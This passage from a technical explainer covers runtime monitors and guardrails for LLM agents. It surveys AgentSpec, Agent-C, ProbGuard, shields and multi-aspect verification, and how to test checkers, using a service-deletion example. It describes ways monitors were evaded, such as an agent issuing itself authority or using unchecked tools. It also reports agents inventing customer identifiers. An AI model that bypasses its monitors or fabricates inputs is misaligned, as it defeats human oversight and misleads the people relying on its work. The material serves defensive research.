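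The assumption that the host program enforces the plan can also fill the gap in the trace for R2. The revised plan switches traffic only if the test of the copy succeeded, so under this assumption entry 3 shows that the lost entry 2 was a successful test. The monitor can then report "satisfied" without a second test.

Cimatti and colleagues add a fourth verdict, "out-of-model", for observations that contradict the assumption. If the log shows a deployment five minutes after a confirmation, the freeze did not work, and the monitor can no longer base verdicts on the freeze.

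### How far ahead existing monitors look

AgentSpec, the rule language with triggers, checks and enforcements, does not look beyond the proposed action. It interrupts the agent before an action, after an action returns a result, and when the agent finishes. If a rule's conditions hold, AgentSpec stops the agent, asks the user, has the language model review its own plan, or runs a predefined action.

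Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The 58 programs in two of the categories did not contain the flaw the instruction asked for, so there was nothing for the rules to flag. They flagged 91% of the remaining 364. Of the 31 they missed, 22 were side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak information indirectly, for example through timing. On inspection, the researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless.

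The rules also stopped a simulated household robot from completing any hazardous task, though its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In tests with a self-driving system, every run obeyed the traffic rules. But the researchers based the coding agent's rules on the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, so the coding test provides little evidence of how well such rules handle dangers nobody has described.

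Agent-C evaluates the proposed call together with the whole trace. Each trace entry contains a call's input and output and any relevant tool state, which the system reads just before the call. With an open-weight model, the system can discard a faulty call and have the model generate another from the same point. Commercial providers don't expose the token probabilities this requires, so with their models the system has to prompt again from the beginning. When the model tries to finish, the solver also checks whether the trace may end there. If the agent has granted a temporary permission and not revoked it, the run ends with an error status.

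Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, conformance rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. With GPT-5, conformance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Open-weight models averaged 37.8% conformance without a guardrail, 82.3% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Agent-C's perfect conformance, like Soteria's, follows from its design.

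*ProbGuard* (2025) predicts many steps ahead by estimating probabilities. Before deployment, it collects traces of the agent's behavior and uses chosen yes-or-no conditions to group situations into a small number of states. From these traces it learns a Markov chain, a table of how often each state leads to each other state. During a run, the monitor uses the agent's current state to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and it intervenes if that probability falls below a user-set threshold.

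Suppose that in earlier migrations the agent asked billing and mailer for their connections after 80% of traffic switches, and went straight to the deletion after the other 20%. If a deletion without asking breaks R3 in 9.75% of cases, as in the earlier example, and one after asking never does, the probability of staying safe after a switch is

1 − 0.20 × 0.0975 = 0.9805

With a threshold of 0.99, the monitor would intervene right after the switch, before the agent proposed the deletion. *ProbGuard* includes a statistical analysis of how far the learned chain may be from the true one when traces are limited. That analysis does not help if the company replaces the agent's language model and the new one behaves differently.

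Shields look furthest ahead. Steven Carr, Nils Jansen, Sebastian Junges and Ufuk Topcu developed them for partially observable Markov decision processes. Their shield tracks the set B of states the agent may be in, and permits an action only if it is safe in every one of them. "Safe" includes what comes later, because the agent must still have a way to avoid every unsafe state, whatever it observes next. If W contains all the sets from which such a way exists, the rule is:

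action a is permitted in B ⟺ every set that a and the next observation can lead to is in W

In the original plan for report-v1, B contains four combinations of connections, and the deletion is safe in only one, so the shield blocks it. The shield lets the agent query billing and mailer, then permits the deletion if neither calls report-v1. The shield would also stop the agent from granting a temporary permission if the tool for revoking it might be down. Granting the permission breaks no rule at that moment, so a monitor that checks one call at a time would allow it.

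To look ahead like this, the shield needs a model of everything that can happen in the environment, but not the exact probabilities. With n states, it may have to consider up to 2ⁿ − 1 sets of states, which is 15 for the four combinations here and more than a billion for 30 states.

| Method | Looks ahead to | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The proposed action | Conditions written as code |
| Agent-C | The proposed call, or the end of the run when the model wants to finish | The trace and the current tool state |
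| *ProbGuard* | Many later steps, as a probability | Traces of earlier runs |
| Shield | Every later step | A model of all possible transitions |

### Combining several monitors

A checker can detect some violations only by combining several kinds of evidence. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans medical evacuations. The agent obtains protected medical status for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and changes the cargo list so that its free text mentions ammunition. To detect the violation, the checker has to track the aircraft's location, keep a record of its protected status, and interpret the text.

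The system therefore has a spatial, a temporal and a semantic monitor. Each gives one of four verdicts, from best to worst: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated, violated. The "presumably" verdicts rest on a heuristic, such as a match with a list of suspicious words. The combined verdict is the worst of the three. By default, the system blocks only definite violations and refers presumed ones to a person, while a precautionary policy blocks both.

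Before a call runs, the system applies its effect to a copy of the world model, evaluates the result and then undoes the change. The real call runs only if the policy permits it. Nine designed attacks gave these results:

| Monitors | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| One | 78% |
| Two | 33% to 56% |
| All three, default policy | 11% |
| All three, precautionary policy | 0% |

With only nine attacks, zero misses is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 30%, so Kekatos and colleagues generated 400 random variants in each of two domains. The full system missed no attack and refused no harmless sequence, which puts the upper limits on the true error rates at about 2%. However, the variants belonged to families of attacks that the researchers had designed, so they don't show how the system would handle other attacks.

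In another test, a simple scripted planner tried to deliver a casualty's record without knowing the release rules. Without the monitors, it broke a rule in 77% of 400 episodes but always delivered the record. With them, it broke no rules and delivered the record in 85% of episodes. It abandoned the other 60 because it could not reach any facility allowed to receive the record.

The four verdicts do not include "unknown". If an object has no recorded location, the system treats every statement about its location as false. A rule that forbids storage outside the EU would therefore pass an archive with no recorded location, as the similar Terraform test did.

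Kekatos and colleagues also found ways around their own monitors. Three tools could place records without triggering the spatial check, so the agent could use them to copy a record directly to a forbidden location. The agent could also issue itself the authority that a rule required. The researchers fixed these problems by extending the check to the three tools and recording who had issued each authority. A company with a correct R3 faces the first problem if one of its tools can delete a service without being checked by the monitor.

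### The interval between check and execution

R3 applies to the state just before the deletion, but the evidence is always a little older. Suppose that new callers of report-v1 appear on average once per 100 hours, independently of each other. The probability that at least one appears within d hours of the check is

1 − e^(−d/100)

| Delay | Probability that R3's verdict is out of date |
|---|---|
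| 1 second | 0.0003% |
| 1 minute | 0.02% |
| 2 hours | 2.0% |
| 24 hours | 21.3% |

Engineers don't deploy software at a constant rate, so the average can be misleading. If all new callers appear during a 40-hour working week, their rate in those hours is 4.2 times the average, and the probability for a two-hour delay is about 8%.

The company has three ways to reduce this risk:

| Method | How it works | Weakness |
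|---|---|---|
| Rechecking | Query the callers again just before the deletion | A short interval remains |
| Locking | Prevent new connections until the deletion is complete | Holds up other people's work |
| Revision test | Delete only if the data behind the verdict has not changed | The platform must support it |

Rechecking is the easiest to add. In the earlier cost example, a violation costs 100, a refusal 5 and a query 1. If one query finds every new caller, rechecking after two hours has an expected cost of about 1.10, compared with 1.98 for relying on the old answer. Rechecking lowers the expected cost once the delay exceeds about an hour. The agent should still recheck after shorter delays if the company treats R3 as a strict rule.

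A lock closes the interval completely, but only if the agent takes the lock before it checks. Otherwise, somebody can add a caller between the check and the lock. The lock also has to cover every way to create a connection, including the separate scheduler that runs mailer's monthly job. It needs a time limit so that a crashed agent doesn't block deployments forever, and the agent must not start a deletion that might still be running when the lock expires.

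A revision test requires no waiting. The delete call includes the revision number of the data that the checker used, and the platform rejects the call if that number has changed. LeanGuard uses revision numbers to detect the same kind of change. The platform must compare the numbers and carry out the deletion in a single operation, because otherwise a new caller could appear between the two steps.

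For R3, the revision number has to cover the outgoing connections of every component. A new connection from mailer changes mailer's settings, not report-v1's, so a revision number for report-v1 alone would stay the same. If the number also covers unrelated settings, frequent changes to those settings will cause the platform to refuse harmless deletions. If nobody records the monthly job, adding it won't change any revision number.

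A revision test would suit the company best if its platform supports one and its connection records are complete. A short deployment freeze followed by a recheck is a reasonable substitute, since few people lose much time if the freeze lasts only a minute.

### Monitoring the assumptions

All these verdicts depend on assumptions about the environment that an ordinary monitor for R2 or R3 does not test. For example, assuming that the deployment freeze holds lets the monitor reach a verdict without reading the deployment log, but without the log it cannot detect that the freeze has failed. The company therefore has to watch for that failure separately.

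In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations of its models had reached real organizations. If an evaluation is supposed to run in an isolated environment, its operators can test the isolation by trying to reach a harmless outside address before the first task and at intervals afterwards. If any attempt succeeds, they should stop the run, regardless of what the agent plans to do next.

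The plan for report-v1 needs at least four such monitors:

| Assumption | Evidence that it has failed |
|---|---|
| Nobody deploys mailer between the check and the deletion | A new release in the deployment log |
| The inventory lists every service | A request to report-v1 from an unlisted sender |
| Every consequential call passes through the monitor | A change in the platform's audit log that is missing from the monitor's trace |
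| The agent is working in the intended environment | An account or network address that does not match the declared one |

These monitors should use a different data source from the verdict they check. For example, if the audit log and the monitor's trace both come from the agent's host program, a call that bypasses that program will be missing from both. Monitors also have limits, since a request log reveals an unlisted service only after that service has made a request.

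When monitoring contradicts an assumption, the checker should withdraw every "pass" that relied on it. If an unlisted service calls report-v1 after step 5, the checker withdraws R3's pass and the deletion has to wait. R2's pass remains valid because it depends only on the backup and its test.

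## Testing the checker and measuring its effect on the task

Any of the company's rules, checker or monitor for retiring report-v1 may contain mistakes. Before relying on a "pass", the company should run the checker on plans with known correct verdicts. It should also measure how the checker affects the agent's work, because an agent that follows R1 to R4 by never finishing a migration is of little use.

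### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | Definition | How it misleads alone |
|---|---|---|
| False pass rate | False passes ÷ plans that break a rule | A checker that stops everything scores 0% |
| False block rate | False blocks ÷ plans that respect the rules | A checker that passes everything scores 0% |
| Share of unknowns | "Unknown" verdicts ÷ all verdicts | A checker that treats every gap as "no" scores 0% |
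| Conformance | Tasks without a violation ÷ all tasks | An agent that does nothing scores 100% |
| Safe success rate | Tasks completed correctly without a violation ÷ all tasks | A harmless refusal and a deleted database both count as zero |
| Delay | Time that checking adds | A checker that looks nothing up is fast |
| Cost | Average spending per task | Cheap tasks may be failed tasks |

The false pass rate also doesn't show how often a "pass" is wrong, because that share rises when more of the agent's plans break a rule. Suppose a checker passes 5% of the plans that break a rule and all the plans that respect the rules. If 40 of 200 plans break a rule, it passes 2 bad plans and 160 good ones, so 1 pass in 81 is wrong. If 100 of the 200 plans break a rule, the same checker passes 5 bad plans and 100 good ones, so 1 pass in 21 is wrong.

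The safe success rate has a different gap, because it doesn't separate harmless failures from harmful ones. Suppose two agents each complete 60 of 100 tasks safely. In the remaining 40, the first agent stops without doing damage, while the second deletes a service that somebody still needs. Both have a safe success rate of 60%, so a tester should report four numbers: completed tasks with and without a violation, and uncompleted tasks with and without one.

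Averages can hide long delays and overstate a checker's cost. In tests of Soteria by He and colleagues, planning with GPT-5.4 mini took a median of 0.53 seconds per conversation turn, but 1% of turns took about eight seconds or more. With Claude Haiku 4.5, Soteria raised the average cost of an airline task from $0.076 without a guardrail to $0.132, but the cost per safely completed task fell from about $0.25 to $0.19 because more tasks were completed safely.

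### Scoring a checker by its own rules

A monitor that blocks every call its formulas forbid will score perfectly on a test that counts violations with the same formulas. The test can reveal a bug in the program, such as a call that bypasses the monitor, but it can't show that the formulas are right.

Sankar and colleagues compared LeanGuard with two other guardrails, ToolSafe and Progent, by replaying every run through LeanGuard's rules and counting the runs in which a forbidden call had taken effect. The share was 2.0% without a guardrail, 1.6% with ToolSafe, 2.6% with Progent and 0.0% with LeanGuard. They acknowledge that LeanGuard's figure "holds by construction". LeanGuard enforces the rules used to score the runs, while the other two enforce different ones, so the comparison is weak evidence of which guardrail protects a shop best.

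An independent test needs at least four things:

1. **Answers from somebody else.** A person who did not write the formulas reads the company's original sentences and decides which plans break them. This person might notice that the draft of R2 accepts a backup of the wrong service.
2. **Facts from another source.** To test R3, the tester can delete report-v1 in a copy of the company's systems and see which services stop working. The copy has to run through the first of the month, when mailer's monthly job starts.
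3. **New plans.** He and colleagues corrected their rules while auditing the results. A tester can keep that benefit by using half the tasks to improve the rules and the other half to score them.
4. **A review of disagreements.** The outside answer may also be wrong, so somebody with access to both sets of evidence has to examine each conflict.

The LeanGuard tests show why the last step matters. A judge model flagged 182 calls that LeanGuard had allowed. LeanGuard has a rule for 108 of them, and most of those conflicts came from the differences in evidence described earlier. Another 69 concerned behavior for which LeanGuard has no rule, such as handing a customer to a human too early. Of these, 23 concerned the order of the customer's requests, which the benchmark's own policy doesn't regulate either. The other 46 are places to look for missing rules, and scoring LeanGuard by its own rules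 would not have found them.

### What zero violations can prove

Even with independent answers, a test without violations leaves some risk. If the true violation rate is p and the tasks are independent, the probability of seeing no violation in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one for which that probability is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

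For the 207 tasks on which He and colleagues tested each model, this gives about 1.4%. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives a quick approximation.

| Tasks, none with a violation | Highest violation rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 43 | 6.7% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 114 | 2.6% |
| 207 | 1.4% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single violation in 207 tasks would raise the upper limit on the violation rate to about 2.3%. To show that fewer than one deletion in a thousand breaks a rule, a company would need almost 3,000 tests without a violation.

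The formula assumes independent tasks. Four models completed the same 207 tasks with Soteria, and treating the 828 results as independent would lower the limit to 0.36%. That would be too optimistic, because a mistake in one formula could affect all four models on the same task.

Many tasks also give the agent little reason to break a rule, so an absence of violations in them is not evidence that the checker works. Without a guardrail, GPT-5.4 mini broke a rule in 59 of the 207 tasks. If those are the tasks that test the checker, zero misses among them is compatible with a miss rate of up to 5%. This estimate is rough because an agent with a plan behaves differently from one without.

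These limits apply only to violations that the test can detect. The 1.4% limit would be informative if an independent reviewer, and not only the monitor's own formulas, had found no violations in the same 207 runs.

### Hiding records on purpose

None of these measures shows how a checker behaves when it sees only part of the environment. A tester can find out by hiding facts whose values are known:

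1. Build a copy of the company's systems in which every connection, backup and location is on record.
2. Collect plans, some of which break a rule, and establish the correct verdict for each from the full records.
3. Remove a random share of the records and run the checker again.
4. Compare the new verdicts with the correct ones.
5. Repeat this with other random selections and other shares.

Suppose that 40 of 200 plans break a rule such as R3, and that each violation shows in exactly one record, for example an entry that mailer calls report-v1. Each of the 160 permitted plans also needs one record to confirm that it is safe. The tester hides 25% of the records. On average, the verdicts are:

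| Plans | Verdict | Closed-world checker | Open-world checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 that break a rule | violation | 30 | 30 |
| | unknown | 0 | 10 |
| | pass | **10** | 0 |
| 160 that respect the rules | pass | 160 | 120 |
| | unknown | 0 | **40** |

The closed-world checker passes 10 of the 40 bad plans. The open-world checker returns "unknown" on those 10 and on 40 good ones. The closed-world checker will usually make between 5 and 15 false passes on a single random selection, so the tester needs several selections before comparing two checkers.

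In the earlier cost example, a violation costs 100, a refusal 5 and a query 1. Both checkers catch the same 30 violations, so those don't affect the comparison. The closed-world checker's 10 false passes cost the company 1,000. The other checker returns "unknown" for 50 plans. If the company refuses them all, it pays 250. If it makes one accurate query for each and refuses only the 10 bad ones, it pays 100.

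The example favors the open-world checker because each good plan needs only one record. R3 needs a report from each of the seven other services. If each report has a 25% chance of being hidden, all seven are visible only 13% of the time, so the open-world checker passes about 21 of the 160 good plans and returns "unknown" on the other 139. For rules like R3, even a modest share of missing records can make an open-world checker almost useless unless the agent can ask for them.

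The tester should try two ways of hiding a record. One is to remove mailer's whole report, which leaves a gap the checker can detect. The other is to delete one line from mailer's list but keep the local closed-world statement that the list is complete. The open-world checker then treats the list as complete and passes the 10 bad plans too. A test that only removes whole reports would miss this weakness.

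Gaps in real records are rarely random. For example, old services may be both the least likely to report their calls and the most likely to depend on report-v1. If the hidden quarter of the records contained half of the violations, the closed-world checker would pass 20 bad plans instead of 10. The tester can check for this by hiding all the records from one service at a time. To test the effect of outdated facts, the tester can also replace current records with last month's.

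### The Verifier Tax

A checker can stop most bad tool calls and still leave the user without a finished task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied this on τ-bench, the predecessor of the τ²-bench tasks used in the Soteria and LeanGuard tests. It compared three designs on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, using two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the simplest design, the model calls tools directly. In Triad, the same model acts as a planner that chooses the next step, an actor that proposes a call, and a verifier that approves or rejects it. Triad-Safety adds the company's rules to the verifier's prompt.

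When the verifier rejects a call, the actor receives the reason and tries again. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal runs anyway so that the conversation can continue. Running every task three times in every design gave 2,970 runs. In the table, the first number is the share of tasks completed, and the second is the share completed without a violation.

| Model and tasks | Direct calls | Triad | Triad-Safety |
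|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier blocked up to 94% of non-compliant actions, yet the safe success rate stayed below 5% in all but one setting. After an intervention, agents completed almost no shop tasks and at most 21% of airline tasks, the rate for GPT-OSS-20B. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as direct calls. The paper calls this extra computation and conversation the verifier tax.

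The safe success rate was between 0% and 2.6% without the verifier and stayed the same or rose slightly with it, so the verifier did not cause the low rate. The share of completed tasks also hardly changed. In these tests the verifier added a lot of overhead for little benefit.

Most violations in the shop involved invented identifiers. In one run with direct calls, a customer did not want to share personal details, so GPT-OSS-20B looked up an account under the name "John Doe" and the zip code "12345". The tool accepted these values, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. The verifier would probably have allowed the call too, because its prompt contains an instruction to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity. Sah and colleagues propose a check in ordinary code that rejects any identifier that does not appear in an earlier tool result. This check resembles the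 provenance rules in Soteria.

The verifier's 94% catch rate and the audit script's results can't be based on the same count of violations. The 94% applies to GPT-OSS-20B's proposals in the shop, where the researchers' script also found an integrity violation, such as an invented identifier, in 93.7% of runs. At least 625 of the 690 runs with a verifier must have contained one. If these were the 6% of violations the verifier missed, it would have stopped about 10,000 others, but it rejected fewer than 2,700 proposals in the whole study. Perhaps the verifier caught most of what its prompt described, while the script looked for something else. The researchers cross-checked the script's labels with GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models they were testing, and report no error rate for it.

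The recovery figures are also weaker than they look:

| What happened during the run | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rejection and no tool error | 21.3% |
| Rejection only | 18.7% |
| Tool error only | 13.1% |
| Both | 7.7% |

Agents completed 18.7% of tasks after a rejection and only 21.3% when nothing went wrong, so the low recovery rate mostly reflects agents that rarely completed any task. For GPT-OSS-20B, the near-zero recovery rate in the shop is based on three safety rejections, and the agent recovered from none of them. By the formula above, the true recovery rate could be as high as 63%.

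In one airline task, the verifier worked as intended. A customer wanted a full refund and claimed to have booked ten hours earlier. The reservation record showed that the booking was more than 24 hours old, so the verifier rejected the refund. The agent explained the policy, held to it when the customer objected, and correctly passed the case to a human.

### Why later systems did better

With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0% of airline tasks safely, and with LeanGuard and feedback, the share of completed tasks fell by less than two percentage points. The three studies differ in several ways that affect these numbers:

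| | Sah and colleagues | He and colleagues (Soteria) | Sankar and colleagues (LeanGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with no checker, airline and shop | 4.9% to 28.7% | 27.2% to 64.0% | 50.0% to 86.0% |
| Checker | A prompted language model | Formulas | Formulas |
| Plan | The next step only | The whole task, verified where possible | None |
| After a block, the agent receives | The reason | The reason and the remaining plan | The broken rule and a hint |
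| Violations counted by | A separate script | The formulas the monitor enforces | The rules LeanGuard enforces |

The models explain part of the difference. An agent that completes 5% of shop tasks without a checker will not complete many with one. The smallest Qwen model in the LeanGuard tests, with 0.8 billion parameters, completed half of its shop tasks, so size alone isn't the reason. The benchmark versions and simulated customers also differed, so the differences in completion rates can't be attributed to the models alone.

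Agents in all three studies could receive the reason for a rejection, so feedback alone cannot explain the gap. Feedback does help, as VIRF showed by comparing rejections with and without explanations. In the LeanGuard tests, agents repeated the same call and were denied again after 30% of denials without feedback and 22% of denials with it. Agents with feedback solved the task in 73% of cases when they met the missing requirement and carried out the action, compared with 35% when they never recovered from a denial.

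A plan for the whole task probably matters more. After a rejection, Soteria's agent still has the rest of its plan, whereas Triad's planner proposes only the next step, so its agent has to work out a new route by itself. This fits the ablation results, in which adding the monitor to an agent with a plan removed the violations without lowering the share of completed tasks.

The scoring also differs, in a way that favors the later systems. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah and colleagues used a script that looked for violations beyond those the verifier's prompt covered, while the Soteria and LeanGuard teams counted breaches of the rules their own monitors enforced. Some of the gap between 5% and 88% would remain under a common standard, but nobody has measured how much. A tester could measure it by running that script on traces from Soteria and LeanGuard, after checking a sample of the script's labels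 by hand.

### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues call the verifier tax the most consequential finding in their systematic review, although it rests on a single study. They use the term differently, to mean a low safe success rate that persists because agents find other unsafe routes after being blocked. Invented identifiers only partly fit that description, because agents also used them without having been blocked.

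The review covers the literature on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for agents. The team searched six databases in May 2026, found 71 distinct records and included 38 studies. They then rated each study's risk of bias:

| Risk of bias | Studies |
|---|---|
| Low | 6 |
| Moderate | 14 |
| High | 12 |
| Not applicable, such as position papers | 6 |

The review also rates the evidence for nine main claims using GRADE, a method from medical research for judging how certain a finding is. Seven of the nine received the lowest rating, "very low", which means that further studies would probably produce substantially different figures, though the claims may still be true. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains, such as airline bookings or household robots. The review also concludes that no existing approach is sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the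 meaning of the original rules, all without making the agent less useful.

The review has its own weaknesses, most of which its authors disclose. They did not preregister the protocol, and they did not keep the number of hits from each database or individual records of excluded papers. One person did the original screening. Three authors later independently screened the results of a repeated search, and their agreement was high (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement).

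A "very low" rating gives the company a reason to run its own tests before copying a design because of its published score. An airline benchmark provides little evidence about R3, since the facts needed to check most airline rules are in one database and those needed for R3 are spread over eight services.

### Agents that could see everything

A checker that returns "unknown" helps only if someone then obtains the missing fact. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on whether agents look for freely available facts. The environments were fully observable, and an agent could request the complete current state at any time.

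The researchers wrote 50 tasks in five domains, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning patients to hospital beds. The agents read each task in ordinary language, while a hidden PDDL model determined whether each action was allowed, whether the agent had reached the goal, and whether any plan could reach it. Ten of the tasks had no solution. This scoring is independent in the sense described above because it doesn't rely on the agent's explanations or a judge model.

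Four models attempted the tasks in two ways. Offline, the model wrote a complete plan in advance. Online, it acted step by step, and the run ended at the first action whose precondition did not hold. An online agent could retrieve the full description with four calls, plan exactly as it would offline, and then carry out the plan. The researchers prove that it therefore never has to do worse. In practice, every model did:

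| | Best offline result | Best online result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 12.5% |

Online agents requested the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. On solvable tasks, 67% of runs ended with an action that was not allowed, compared with 66% when a critic, a second call to the same model, reviewed each proposal. The critic read the same history as the agent and could not request the state itself. Its rejections also raised the share of runs that used up their call budget from 0.6% to 15.0%. A checker for report-v1 should therefore query mailer itself or require the query as a step in the plan, since an agent might not request the state otherwise.

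The agents also recognized an impossible task in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%), and wrongly declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440. The company's task is impossible if mailer needs report-v1 and nobody is allowed to change mailer, because then no plan can both delete the service and respect R3. An agent like these would probably keep proposing deletions, so the company needs a limit on attempts and a person who takes over when the agent reaches it. A test set should include impossible tasks, because otherwise an agent that never gives up looks better than it is.

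These percentages probably don't carry over to current agents. The researchers deliberately chose older models that weren't trained for long reasoning, and each configuration attempted each task once. With 40 solvable tasks, a difference between two offline methods had to reach 25 percentage points to remain significant after their statistical correction, and none did.

Their benchmark would be a good basis for the hidden-record test. The PDDL model already contains every correct answer, so a tester could remove facts from the state given to the checker and leave the model unchanged. Running the test with 5%, 25% and 50% of the facts hidden would show how quickly the checker's passes become unreliable.
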